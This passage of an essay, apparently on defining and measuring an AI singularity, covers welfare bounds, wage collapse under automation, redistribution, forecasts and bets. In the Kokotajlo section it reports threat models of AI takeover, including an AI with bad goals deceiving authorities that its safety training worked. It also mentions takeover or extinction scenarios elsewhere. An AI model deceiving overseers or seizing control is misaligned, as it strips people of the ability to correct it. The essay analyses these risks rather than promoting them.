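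This index also covers a narrower group than Jones and Klenow's. For the decades with most of the measured gains, it reflects the choices of young men in paid work. Children, retired people and future generations affect it only to the extent that those men cared about them.

### Why unlimited consumption may add little

A growth singularity might make people enormously rich without making them much better off. Jones (2023) shows this in *The A.I. Dilemma* with a standard utility function. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

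Set today's average consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. The utility of a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ, the curvature parameter, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant. If γ is 2, this becomes

u(c) = ū − 1/c.

At today's consumption (c = 1), marginal utility is 1/c² = 1. A year of life worth 6 units of consumption therefore has a utility of 6, so ū − 1 = 6 and ū = 7. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, and utility approaches 7 but never exceeds it. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), u(c) = 6 + ln(c), which has no upper limit.

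| Consumption, compared with today | Utility if γ = 2 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 7 | Unlimited |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption makes the average American only 17 per cent better off, and the first doubling provides half of that gain.

Jones uses the model to calculate what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for a singularity that delivered infinite consumption immediately. If people would otherwise stay at a utility of 6 forever, they should accept a risk of up to 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring much of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 per cent. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists commonly use values of γ above 1.

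Longer lives can bring much larger gains than higher consumption, because each extra year adds its full utility. Without discounting, 100 years at today's consumption are worth 600 units of utility, 100 years of infinite consumption are worth 700, and 200 years at today's consumption are worth 1,200. In Jones's full model, which discounts the future, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 7 to 30 per cent. A believable promise to slow ageing would therefore be worth far more than a promise of material abundance.

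The ceiling of 7, however, depends on the range of goods staying the same. The banker Nathan Rothschild had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, and no quantity of the goods then on sale could have saved him. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling, which would explain why they find much larger gains since 1940 than the conventional method gives. Jones's result is therefore a limit on the value of having more of existing goods, and is little guide to the value of inventions.

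The same formula shows why distribution matters. Someone who consumes half the average has a utility of 7 − 2 = 5. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6, a gain as large as the average person would get from unlimited consumption.

### How wages can collapse and recover

Most people live mainly on wages, and wages can fall while output rises. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Machines can do a fraction Φ of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. In a simple case, with K machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output per worker and the wage are

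Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²) and w = Y² × (1 − Φ)².

Suppose there are nine machines per worker.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, automation helps workers because they can concentrate on the tasks that limit production. Later, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, a worker earns no more than a machine does, and the wage is back at its starting level, although output is ten times higher.

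The wage can recover if investors build more machines, since people then become scarce again. With 27 machines per worker and the last 10 per cent of tasks still reserved for people, the wage rises to 6.25. But if machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse and then recover after a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. If machines take over every task within 5 or 20 years, growth is about ten times faster than usual, but wages collapse. Society could prevent this wage collapse by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even when machines could do them.

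Wages may not collapse under full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that workers' share of income falls towards zero, but wages can still rise, as they do in Nordhaus's simulation. They compare robots to immigrants. If robots' abilities differ somewhat from people's, the two groups gain from trade and wages rise. Wages can fall if robots become so productive that investors stop buying equipment for human workers, or if scarce land limits production.

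Lower wages do not necessarily mean lower welfare, either. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household supplies the labour and owns all the machines, so its income in the table doubles from 5 to 10 even though its wage falls from 4 to 1. But real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and many own hardly any.

### A boom that goes to the owners of capital

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how this might look in the United States by 2030. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, compares three scenarios with an economy that has no AI. "Cognitive workers" are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

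| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

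In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP is about a third higher than it would have been, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction and electrical work, are 34 per cent higher because labour there has become relatively scarce. Growth of 15 per cent would be below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent but more than three times the fastest annual rate of the dot-com boom, and it would still leave millions of people worse off.

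The wage results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. If the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9 per cent lower than without AI. If investors can add capital without any rise in the return they demand, the average wage is 30 per cent higher. The baseline assumption lies between these cases, and under it the average wage is about 10 per cent higher.

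Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model calculates only what the economy can supply, not whether people can afford to buy it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission. As in the example of the island of fish and coconuts, a lack of buyers could make both GDP and employment lower than in the table.

### The case for redistribution

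A richer society could compensate the people who lose. In the extreme scenario, the economy's total gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off on average. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, America's main programmes for pensions and older people's healthcare. Since capital would receive 55 per cent of income, an additional tax of about a sixth on capital income could pay for the transfer.

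The case for redistribution is stronger because an extra dollar is worth more to people who consume less. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, it is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half the average as to the average person. Trammell agrees that redistribution is very valuable at any given time, even if it causes a one-off loss of output. Redistribution also has an advantage over slowing automation, which Korinek and Suh find could help workers only by giving up a growing share of output.

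Anthropic (2026) likewise describes the central challenge as sharing the gains widely rather than stimulating growth. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes to fund a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or schemes that give people shares in companies, but Anthropic is less certain about the right answers if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

The calculation shows that compensation would be affordable, but governments might not provide it. Korinek and colleagues note that compensation mostly did not happen on its own after past disruptions, such as the damage that Chinese imports did to some American regions. A government can tax only the capital within its reach, so a country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI companies may have few gains to share.

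Compensation could be expensive. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which new capital is hard to add and firms use AI widely even though it is only somewhat better than the workers it replaces. GDP rises by 7 per cent, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 per cent of the gain. Heavy taxes on capital might also discourage the investment that lets wages recover in Korinek and Suh's model. Giving people a stake in the machines early would avoid some of this difficulty, because they would receive part of the gains directly.

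### An economy that no longer needs people

Redistribution works only if people keep enough control to carry it out. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define a technological singularity as a state in which the economy and civilisation no longer need human input. Output could then grow about as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which they estimate grows by 20 to 30 per cent a year. That would meet or exceed Nordhaus's threshold.

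Such an economy wouldn't need human customers either. Automated companies could mine materials, build machines and sell them to one another, and the new machines would count as investment in GDP even if nobody consumed anything. Growiec and Prettner argue that people would benefit only if the AI systems in control had goals compatible with human flourishing. In their best scenario, the systems have such goals and people enjoy rapidly growing abundance. In others, humanity dies out, either when AI takes over or later, perhaps after the AI gains a new capability, and output could continue to grow without people.

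Growiec and Prettner expect AI to take over important decisions, partly because firms that keep slower human decision-makers will lose to firms that do not. Laws could prevent this for a time, but Growiec and Prettner doubt that such restraint would last. This forecast, which is as much about politics as technology, is the most disputable part of their argument. Their policy conclusion requires much weaker assumptions. If utility is bounded, as in Jones's model when γ is 2, even a small risk of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, because the most that people can gain is modest compared with what they could lose.

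Measures of average welfare also handle extinction and other mass deaths poorly. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity and the survivors later regained their old standard of living, an index of average welfare would return to its old level. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) counts the number of people as well as how much each consumes. In its measure, population growth of 1 per cent has been worth nearly as much as growth of 3 per cent in consumption per person, on average across countries since 1960. On this basis, if half the population died, welfare would remain lower even after the survivors' living standards recovered.

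Philosophers have long disagreed about whether having fewer people counts as a loss of welfare, since someone who is never born does not miss the life they might have had. A fast-growing economy with very few people would pass a test of average welfare if those people lived extremely well, but it could fail badly on total welfare.

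## Arguments over whether change without gains should count

Two people can agree about what AI has done, how fast the economy has grown and how well people live, yet disagree about whether a singularity has begun, because only one of them thinks a singularity must bring gains. People who require gains also disagree about whether those gains must be higher output or better lives, and an argument for one requirement may not support the other.

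### The case for requiring output

An enthusiast who wants to show that technology is accelerating can choose from hundreds of test scores, prices and lists of inventions, some of which will look impressive by chance. Chance can also set off one or two of the indicators in Stanford's tracker. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which disputes the view that AI will spread as slowly as earlier inventions did, accepts that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness. Economic output is harder to fake because customers have to want a product enough to pay for it, and the statisticians who add up the sales have no stake in AI.

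This is a good reason to trust output more than a hand-picked benchmark. But people can also prevent cherry-picking by choosing a capability measure in advance, and measuring output also requires choices. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American AI output in 2025 was $251 billion or $31 trillion, depending on which year's prices they used. So output deserves heavy weight as evidence, but it does not follow that technological change must raise output to be real.

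Economists often define technical progress as more output from the same inputs, which gives them another reason for the requirement. In a review for The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus called this kind of growth intensive, to distinguish it from growth in total output. If a farm buys more advanced tractors but still harvests 100 tonnes of wheat with the same workers and the same spending on equipment, it has had no intensive growth. On this view, rapid technical progress without productivity gains is close to a contradiction. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest that productivity may be the closest available proxy for what writers on long-term history mean by progress.

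A proxy such as output per hour can miss important changes. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed world politics far more than they changed output per hour. Economists also recognise important technologies before the gains arrive. Carollo and colleagues describe a "general purpose technology" as one that raises productivity for many years, but they identify it by whether it spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. They think AI appears to have all three characteristics, although its effect on productivity has so far been small.

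The last argument is that AI companies should be accountable for their promises. If they ask investors and the public for money and patience because of promised gains, they can't fairly declare success when only test scores have risen. Moll and Imas list some of the growth AI insiders have told people to expect. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could see growth of 30 per cent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Fisher and Severini report that Altman wrote in 2021 of a future that would be "unimaginably great".

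That is right, but it applies only to people who made the promises. Vinge made no such forecast, so the argument can't add a condition to his definition. The promises also differ. Aschenbrenner's is about output and Altman's is about how good life will be, so the first could come true without the second.

### What Gordon's growth data can refute

The economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known argument from growth data against the idea of a singularity. In *The end of economic growth*, an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) described how the century after the American Civil War freed people from daily manual labour, household drudgery and darkness. American productivity grew quickly until about 1970 and more slowly afterwards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, which contrasts him with Kurzweil, Gordon believes that change itself began to slow then.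 He finds recent inventions impressive, but thinks they have not transformed everyday life as the internal combustion engine, the refrigerator and the elevator did.

Gordon's data are a serious problem for Kurzweil, who believes that technological progress has been accelerating. If its pace doubled every decade, it was 32 times faster in 2020 than in 1970. Productivity grew no faster, so each unit of progress must have raised productivity by at most 1/32 as much as in 1970. Bottlenecks and unmeasured benefits might explain part of this drop. A simpler explanation is that Kurzweil's measure of progress has little to do with technology's effect on the economy.

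The same data are weak evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, which starts only when machines can design better machines. No machine could do that in the 1980s, so slow growth then is not evidence about what would happen once machines can. Marginal Revolution's *My review of Robert Gordon’s Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) judged Gordon "probably right about the past, but wrong about the future". The reviewer's main reservation was that Gordon thinks he can predict productivity growth with considerable accuracy.

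Gordon also applies two different standards. Productivity figures measure output, while his comparison with the refrigerator concerns how people live. A free medical chatbot that prevented half of all early deaths would easily meet the second standard but might hardly affect productivity figures. His data are therefore most directly relevant to a growth-based definition. Indeed, Nordhaus introduced his singularity hypothesis as the opposite of the view that growth is slowing, and cited Gordon as one of those who hold that view.

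### Why the older definitions leave out benefit

Von Neumann spoke of a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them, but did not say whether the change would be good. Vinge more explicitly allowed for a bad outcome. In the abstract of his essay, which appears in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the human era would end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence, and asked whether anybody could guide events "so that we may survive". That question would make no sense if a singularity had to benefit people. In a passage that Afflictor quotes, Vinge says the consequences would be much faster progress and still more intelligent machines.

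The people who introduce a word do not control its meaning forever. Physicists still use the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", although they split atoms long ago. Economists may likewise give "singularity" a new meaning, as Hanson and Nordhaus did openly. But the word's original meaning did not require benefits, so anyone who adds that requirement should tell their readers.

The possibility of extinction is a stronger objection to a welfare requirement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) presents the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Under a welfare-based definition, that extinction would not count as a singularity. An adviser could then truthfully tell a government that no singularity will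 cause human extinction, but the government would learn nothing about whether AI could cause it.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the bad outcome needs another name, such as "AI catastrophe", and that renaming a danger does not make it smaller. They are right, but the requirement still makes misunderstanding more likely, and it adds little because anyone who wants to discuss the good outcome can already call it a "beneficial singularity".

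A welfare requirement would also mean that nobody could know a singularity had begun until they knew how it had turned out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI that can replace human researchers might compress decades of progress into years or months. The result might be longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, or an AI takeover. Fisher and Severini treat whether AI will transform society as a question that comes before whether the transformation will help or harm.

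None of this counts against requiring output, since an economy of machines could keep growing after the last person had died.

### Could AI take control before growth speeds up?

The best argument against requiring output growth is that AI could take irreversible control before world output accelerates. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this to be an extended period rather than a single day.

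Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the loss of control as two effects of advances in AI, each of which requires its own set of abilities and comes after its own delay. Suppose that in 2030 AI acquires the abilities that could speed up growth, but firms need six years to put them to use. In 2032 it acquires the abilities needed to take control, and it uses them within a year. People then lose control in 2033, three years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful abilities came first. With other dates, growth would pick up first. He argues that anyone who expects the two events to coincide must explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

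He gives several reasons why people might lose control first.

- AI can replace workers across the economy only if it costs less than they do. A single AI system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth having as the power behind a political faction.
- Faster growth requires new products, tests and factories, and established firms get in the way. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
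- An AI system with bad goals need not seize power openly. It may only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training worked and that its critics are paranoid, after which time is on its side.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it, so the economy would not benefit from it.
- Weaker AI could do irreversible damage in human hands, for example if persuasion tools left society unable to reason about the risks.
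- Destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo believes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can speed up the world economy.

He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and the rest of the world could do little to reverse this. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

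A reader challenged this precedent, pointing out that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 per cent a year in the next two centuries. World population growth had also risen, roughly doubling. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because growth first seemed to take off then, and that the point of no return had come earlier. But he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

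Another objection is that AI has far more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so economic growth should accelerate somewhat before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that a visible rise in world growth might require AI to automate something like 30 per cent of human tasks. He thinks AI could plausibly do enough by then to make at least one kind of takeover possible. This reply is convincing for world GDP, which responds only to very widespread automation, but less so for more sensitive economic measures. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better guide.

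Critics also say that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise measure of the right thing. He proposes to judge the speed of a take-off by what happens before the point of no return:

1. whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn
2. whether AI systems are varied
3. whether people are alarmed
4. whether many groups have advanced AI
5. how strange the world has become

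These features matter more for safety than GDP does, but an enthusiast could find something strange in any year, so cherry-picking is again a problem.

Kokotajlo does not claim to have shown that people will lose control to AI before growth accelerates, and he considers the opposite order plausible too. But the possibility is enough to raise a problem for definitions based on growth. If AI took control in 2033 and growth rose from 3 to 300 per cent in 2036, such a definition would date the singularity three years after people lost their last chance to do anything about it. An economist could accept this and call the takeover a different event, but it would still be a serious mistake to wait for growth before worrying about a takeover.

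### Is an intelligence explosion the right alarm?

Many people who worry about AI watch for an intelligence explosion instead of economic growth. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) doubts that this is the right way to frame discussions of AI safety. He says almost every such discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether people should slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

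Smith sets out the debate before questioning it. On one side, Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, and that each improvement in AI should speed up research less than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated, but that each further step takes more resources. On the other side, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check the results. In mathematics, AI went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

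This evidence concerns how fast AI will improve, which is only part of the safety question. Kokotajlo's list includes dangers that require no explosion, such as persuasion tools and reckless companies. An explosion might also do no harm if people could control what came out of it. Smith's doubt is therefore reasonable.

Speed still matters because it determines how long people have to notice and correct failures. If AI took five years to go from matching experts to far surpassing them, developers could learn from several generations of models, but if it took five months, they might not have time to learn from even one. Evidence that an explosion is unlikely should make people somewhat less worried, but it does not show that AI is safe. A definition based on change can therefore fail to warn people of danger, just as one based on growth can.

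### Separate measures for separate questions

Trammell suggests a different measure for each question rather than a single test, and he expects no general-purpose replacement for GDP. He would track energy consumption to measure how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources. He would measure how well off people are with an improved version of the index that he and Jones built from interest rates and the value of a statistical life. He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world will *feel* as if it is changing, provided that people's spending on a good is a decent guide to how much attention they pay to it.

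That condition often fails for free goods. Someone might talk to a free AI companion for four hours a day, which would transform their life but account for none of their spending. Trammell's list also lacks a measure of who is in control, so anyone worried about a takeover would need to add one, perhaps starting from Kokotajlo's suggestions.

The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics, yet could widen wealth inequality, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). This is a further reason to track several quantities, since data on the distribution of wealth might show a change that GDP alone would not.

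Splitting the question also clarifies what each piece of evidence supports. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the views of many AI researchers into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed. A new mathematical proof by an AI model may support the first claim while providing almost no evidence for the third.

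The risk of having five measures is that an enthusiast can announce a singularity whenever one of them jumps. Trammell's approach avoids this only if people choose the question first and then keep to the measure that answers it. Governments rarely need the same trigger for every action, although they might object to not having a single one. They could base a rule about dangerous AI models on what the models can do, and extra support for workers on labour's share of income, without deciding whether a singularity has begun.

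### Four test cases

The three types of definition give different answers in cases where change, output and welfare come apart.

| Case | Change-based | Growth-based | Welfare-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant free goods, with ordinary GDP growth | Yes, if technology or machine intelligence has accelerated enough | No | Depends on what the free goods do for people |
| AI takes control before growth speeds up | Yes, if the AI is superhuman | Not yet | No |
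| Fast growth with no human benefit | Yes, if superhuman AI or accelerating technology drives it | Yes for Nordhaus, no for Hanson | No |
| A race in which rivals' advances cancel out | Yes, if the advances are large enough | Depends on how statisticians value them | No |

Suppose free AI medicine raises life expectancy from 80 to 100 within 20 years, while consumption per person grows by an ordinary 2 per cent a year. In Jones and Klenow's simplest formula, longer lives add 1.25 to the logarithm of welfare and consumption growth adds 0.40. Welfare therefore rises about 5.2-fold, just passing the invented test of a fivefold rise. If the free goods were instead entertainment worth 18 per cent of people's income, welfare would rise only about 1.8-fold and fail the test. Whether abundant free goods raise welfare enough to pass therefore depends on what the goods are.

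Trammell's model in which every good eventually becomes free is not an example of this case, though it looks like an even clearer one. Each free good adds at most one unit of welfare, and goods become free at a steady rate, so welfare rises by the same amount in every period and nothing accelerates overall. If goods became free ten times as fast, GDP would also grow ten times as fast, so flat GDP growth in this model does not hide an acceleration.

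Whether an early AI takeover counts as a singularity under Vinge's definition depends on the kind of AI involved. A secret superintelligence would meet the definition on the day it took control. A government that entrenched itself using AI that was only as persuasive as a human would not, although the loss of control might be just as permanent. People who use Vinge's definition to warn of takeovers could therefore miss some too.

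Growth-based definitions differ on whether fast growth counts as a singularity if people do not benefit. An economy might produce 100 units, of which people consume 80 and firms invest 20. If output grows by 25 per cent a year for ten years and all the extra goes into new machines, output reaches 931 while consumption stays at 80. This is a singularity under Nordhaus's definition, which uses output, but not under Hanson's, which uses consumption per person.

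In the last case, two countries keep doubling the power of their military AI, and neither becomes safer. Fisher and Severini note that competition was one of the forces that Vinge expected to produce a singularity, since nobody wants a rival to get there first. He would therefore have no reason to exclude a race that produced superhuman minds. The effect on GDP is largely a matter of accounting. Suppose military AI makes up 5 per cent of spending, its power doubles every year, and the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent. If statisticians count doubled power as doubled output, GDP grows by

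0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%.

If the systems are valued at their production cost, and that cost grows with the rest of the economy, GDP grows by only 2 per cent. In this example, output can rise quickly without anyone gaining from it, even though it may be hard to fake.

### Disagreements about words, facts and values

People can test whether a disagreement is only about words by describing the case without the word "singularity" and checking whether they still disagree. In the case of free medicine, two people might agree that lives are 20 years longer, that GDP is growing by 2 per cent and that machines do most research. If they differ only on whether to call this a singularity, their disagreement is about the word, and more data would not resolve it.

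Other disagreements remain even when the vocabulary changes. Whether AI could take control before growth speeds up and whether automated research would keep accelerating are questions of fact, though people may be unable to settle them now. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they differ in their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Fisher and Severini similarly trace the dispute to assumptions about history and technological change that expertise in AI cannot confirm. These explanations show why the disagreement lasts, but one side will still turn out to be wrong about growth in the 2030s.

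Temperament may also matter. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed".

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about values. Two people might both expect a 5 per cent risk of extinction and a 95 per cent chance of ending most disease, yet disagree about whether to go ahead. They might also disagree about whose gains count. If a boom doubles average income but leaves most people's incomes unchanged, someone who cares about the total may call it a success, while someone who cares most about the poor may call it a failure. And if the machines in a fast-growing economy could themselves be well or badly off, they might benefit even if no humans did.

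Complaints about the singularity often mix different kinds of disagreement. "It can't be a singularity, because ordinary people are no better off" combines a claim about living standards, a view about who should gain and a choice of definition. An AI company can answer this complaint by pointing out that Vinge's definition doesn't mention ordinary people. The company would find it harder to answer a critic who didn't use the word "singularity" and asked why ordinary people had not received the gains the company promised.

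## Writing a forecast or bet that can be settled

Before two people can bet on a singularity, they have to agree on a quantity, a source for the figures, a threshold and a deadline. The economist Arnold Kling came close to doing this in 2005. According to FAI, he wrote that if American output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would easily cover the rising cost of the welfare state. By 2025 output per person had not even doubled, so Kling's condition was not met, whichever data series he meant.

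EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports an argument by Anthropic's Jack Clark that American GDP could reach that level under "singularity-like conditions". Anyone betting on this would first have to agree whether to adjust for inflation, because that could decide a close result. American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. With real growth of 2.5 per cent a year and inflation of 2.5 per cent, it would reach almost $40 trillion by 2030 without any singularity. Reaching $44 trillion takes growth of 7.3 per cent a year. All of that is real growth if the $44 trillion is in 2025 prices, but if it is in 2030 prices, the same inflation rate leaves real growth of only about 4.6 per cent a year.

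### Thresholds for world growth

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Kokotajlo quotes, thinks of transformative AI as software that would make world output grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever that is profitable. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it would then grow by about 30 per cent.

That assumption makes Cotra's definition hard to bet on. If regulators kept the software out of hospitals and building sites, growth might stay at 3 per cent even though the software met her definition. Bettors would also have to agree on what had caused any acceleration. A plain threshold of 30 per cent growth avoids both problems.

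A fixed growth rate is also a safer threshold than a multiple of current growth. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that British output per person grew by only 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652. Ten times that is 0.7 per cent, a rate that was fairly common in single years early in the Industrial Revolution. Ten times today's growth would be far more unusual. Clancy prefers to compare accelerations with normal year-to-year variation. By that standard, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 per cent a year.

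The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of how suddenly growth takes off. In Kokotajlo's wording, a take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years takes growth of 18.9 per cent a year. If output grows by 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and then doubles in a year, the take-off is slow, because output rose by a factor of 2.4 in the first four years. If it grows by 3, 5, 10 and 25 per cent before doubling in a year, the take-off is fast, because output rose by a factor of 1.5 in those four years.

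Without the phrase "before the start", the four years could include the one-year doubling itself, and almost any take-off would count as slow. Christiano's test gives no result if output never doubles in a year, so bettors would need a deadline and a rule for that case.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, have bet on the 30 per cent threshold. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan agrees to pay if inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043. He stakes $2,000 against Barnett's $500, both in shares bought in 2023, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Caplan later overstates the threshold when he asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. Barnett needs a rise of only 30 per cent,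 since the terms say 130 per cent *of* the peak, not 130 per cent above it.

Lower thresholds produce answers sooner but let in ordinary catch-up growth. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil suggests asking when American or world growth will exceed 5 per cent for a couple of years in a row. Suppose countries with 40 per cent of world output grew by 10 per cent a year by copying existing technology, while the rest grew by 2 per cent. World growth would then be

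0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%,

with no help from AI. A question about the United States mostly avoids this problem, because it has few richer countries to copy.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Questions on forecasting platforms can be much looser. Traders in Manifold's market *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033* gave a 24 per cent chance to an option labelled "singularity / intelligence explosion". The user who created the market listed AI companies' revenues and valuations, the state of the economy and benchmark scores as the main factors. If revenues soared while GDP growth stayed at 2 per cent, traders would have to guess how the creator would weigh the two.

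*The Age of AI is starting to bloom* cites another Manifold question, on whether AI will produce a "clearly noticeable shift" in American GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity by 2028. Traders put the chance at 30 per cent, but one person may see a clear shift where another sees noise. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked leading economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person. Two economists could give the same answer even if one had an extra half a percentage point in mind and the other had five.

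Adding conditions to a bet does not necessarily improve it. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling discusses a bet by the AI sceptic Freddie deBoer, who wins only if all his conditions hold, so each one gives him another way to lose. One condition is that no occupational category loses half its jobs by February 2029. Kling points out that deBoer could lose the bet because a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

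### The 15 per cent bet

Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, the optimists win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier.

| Expects such growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
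| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bet had apparently grown by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, and adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to the optimists and Robin Hanson to the sceptics.

At odds of four to one, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent, so the bet shows only that the optimists put the chance above that and the sceptics put it below. The true break-even point may be nearer 25 per cent, because a dollar is worth less to people who have just become richer. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, a 15 per cent rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about a quarter. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers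 the disagreement genuine.

The prior-peak rule excludes rebounds from recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6 per cent in that year, but growth from the prior peak is zero, and people are no richer than before the recession. The rule can make the bet harder for the optimists to win but never easier, because output a year earlier is never above the prior peak.

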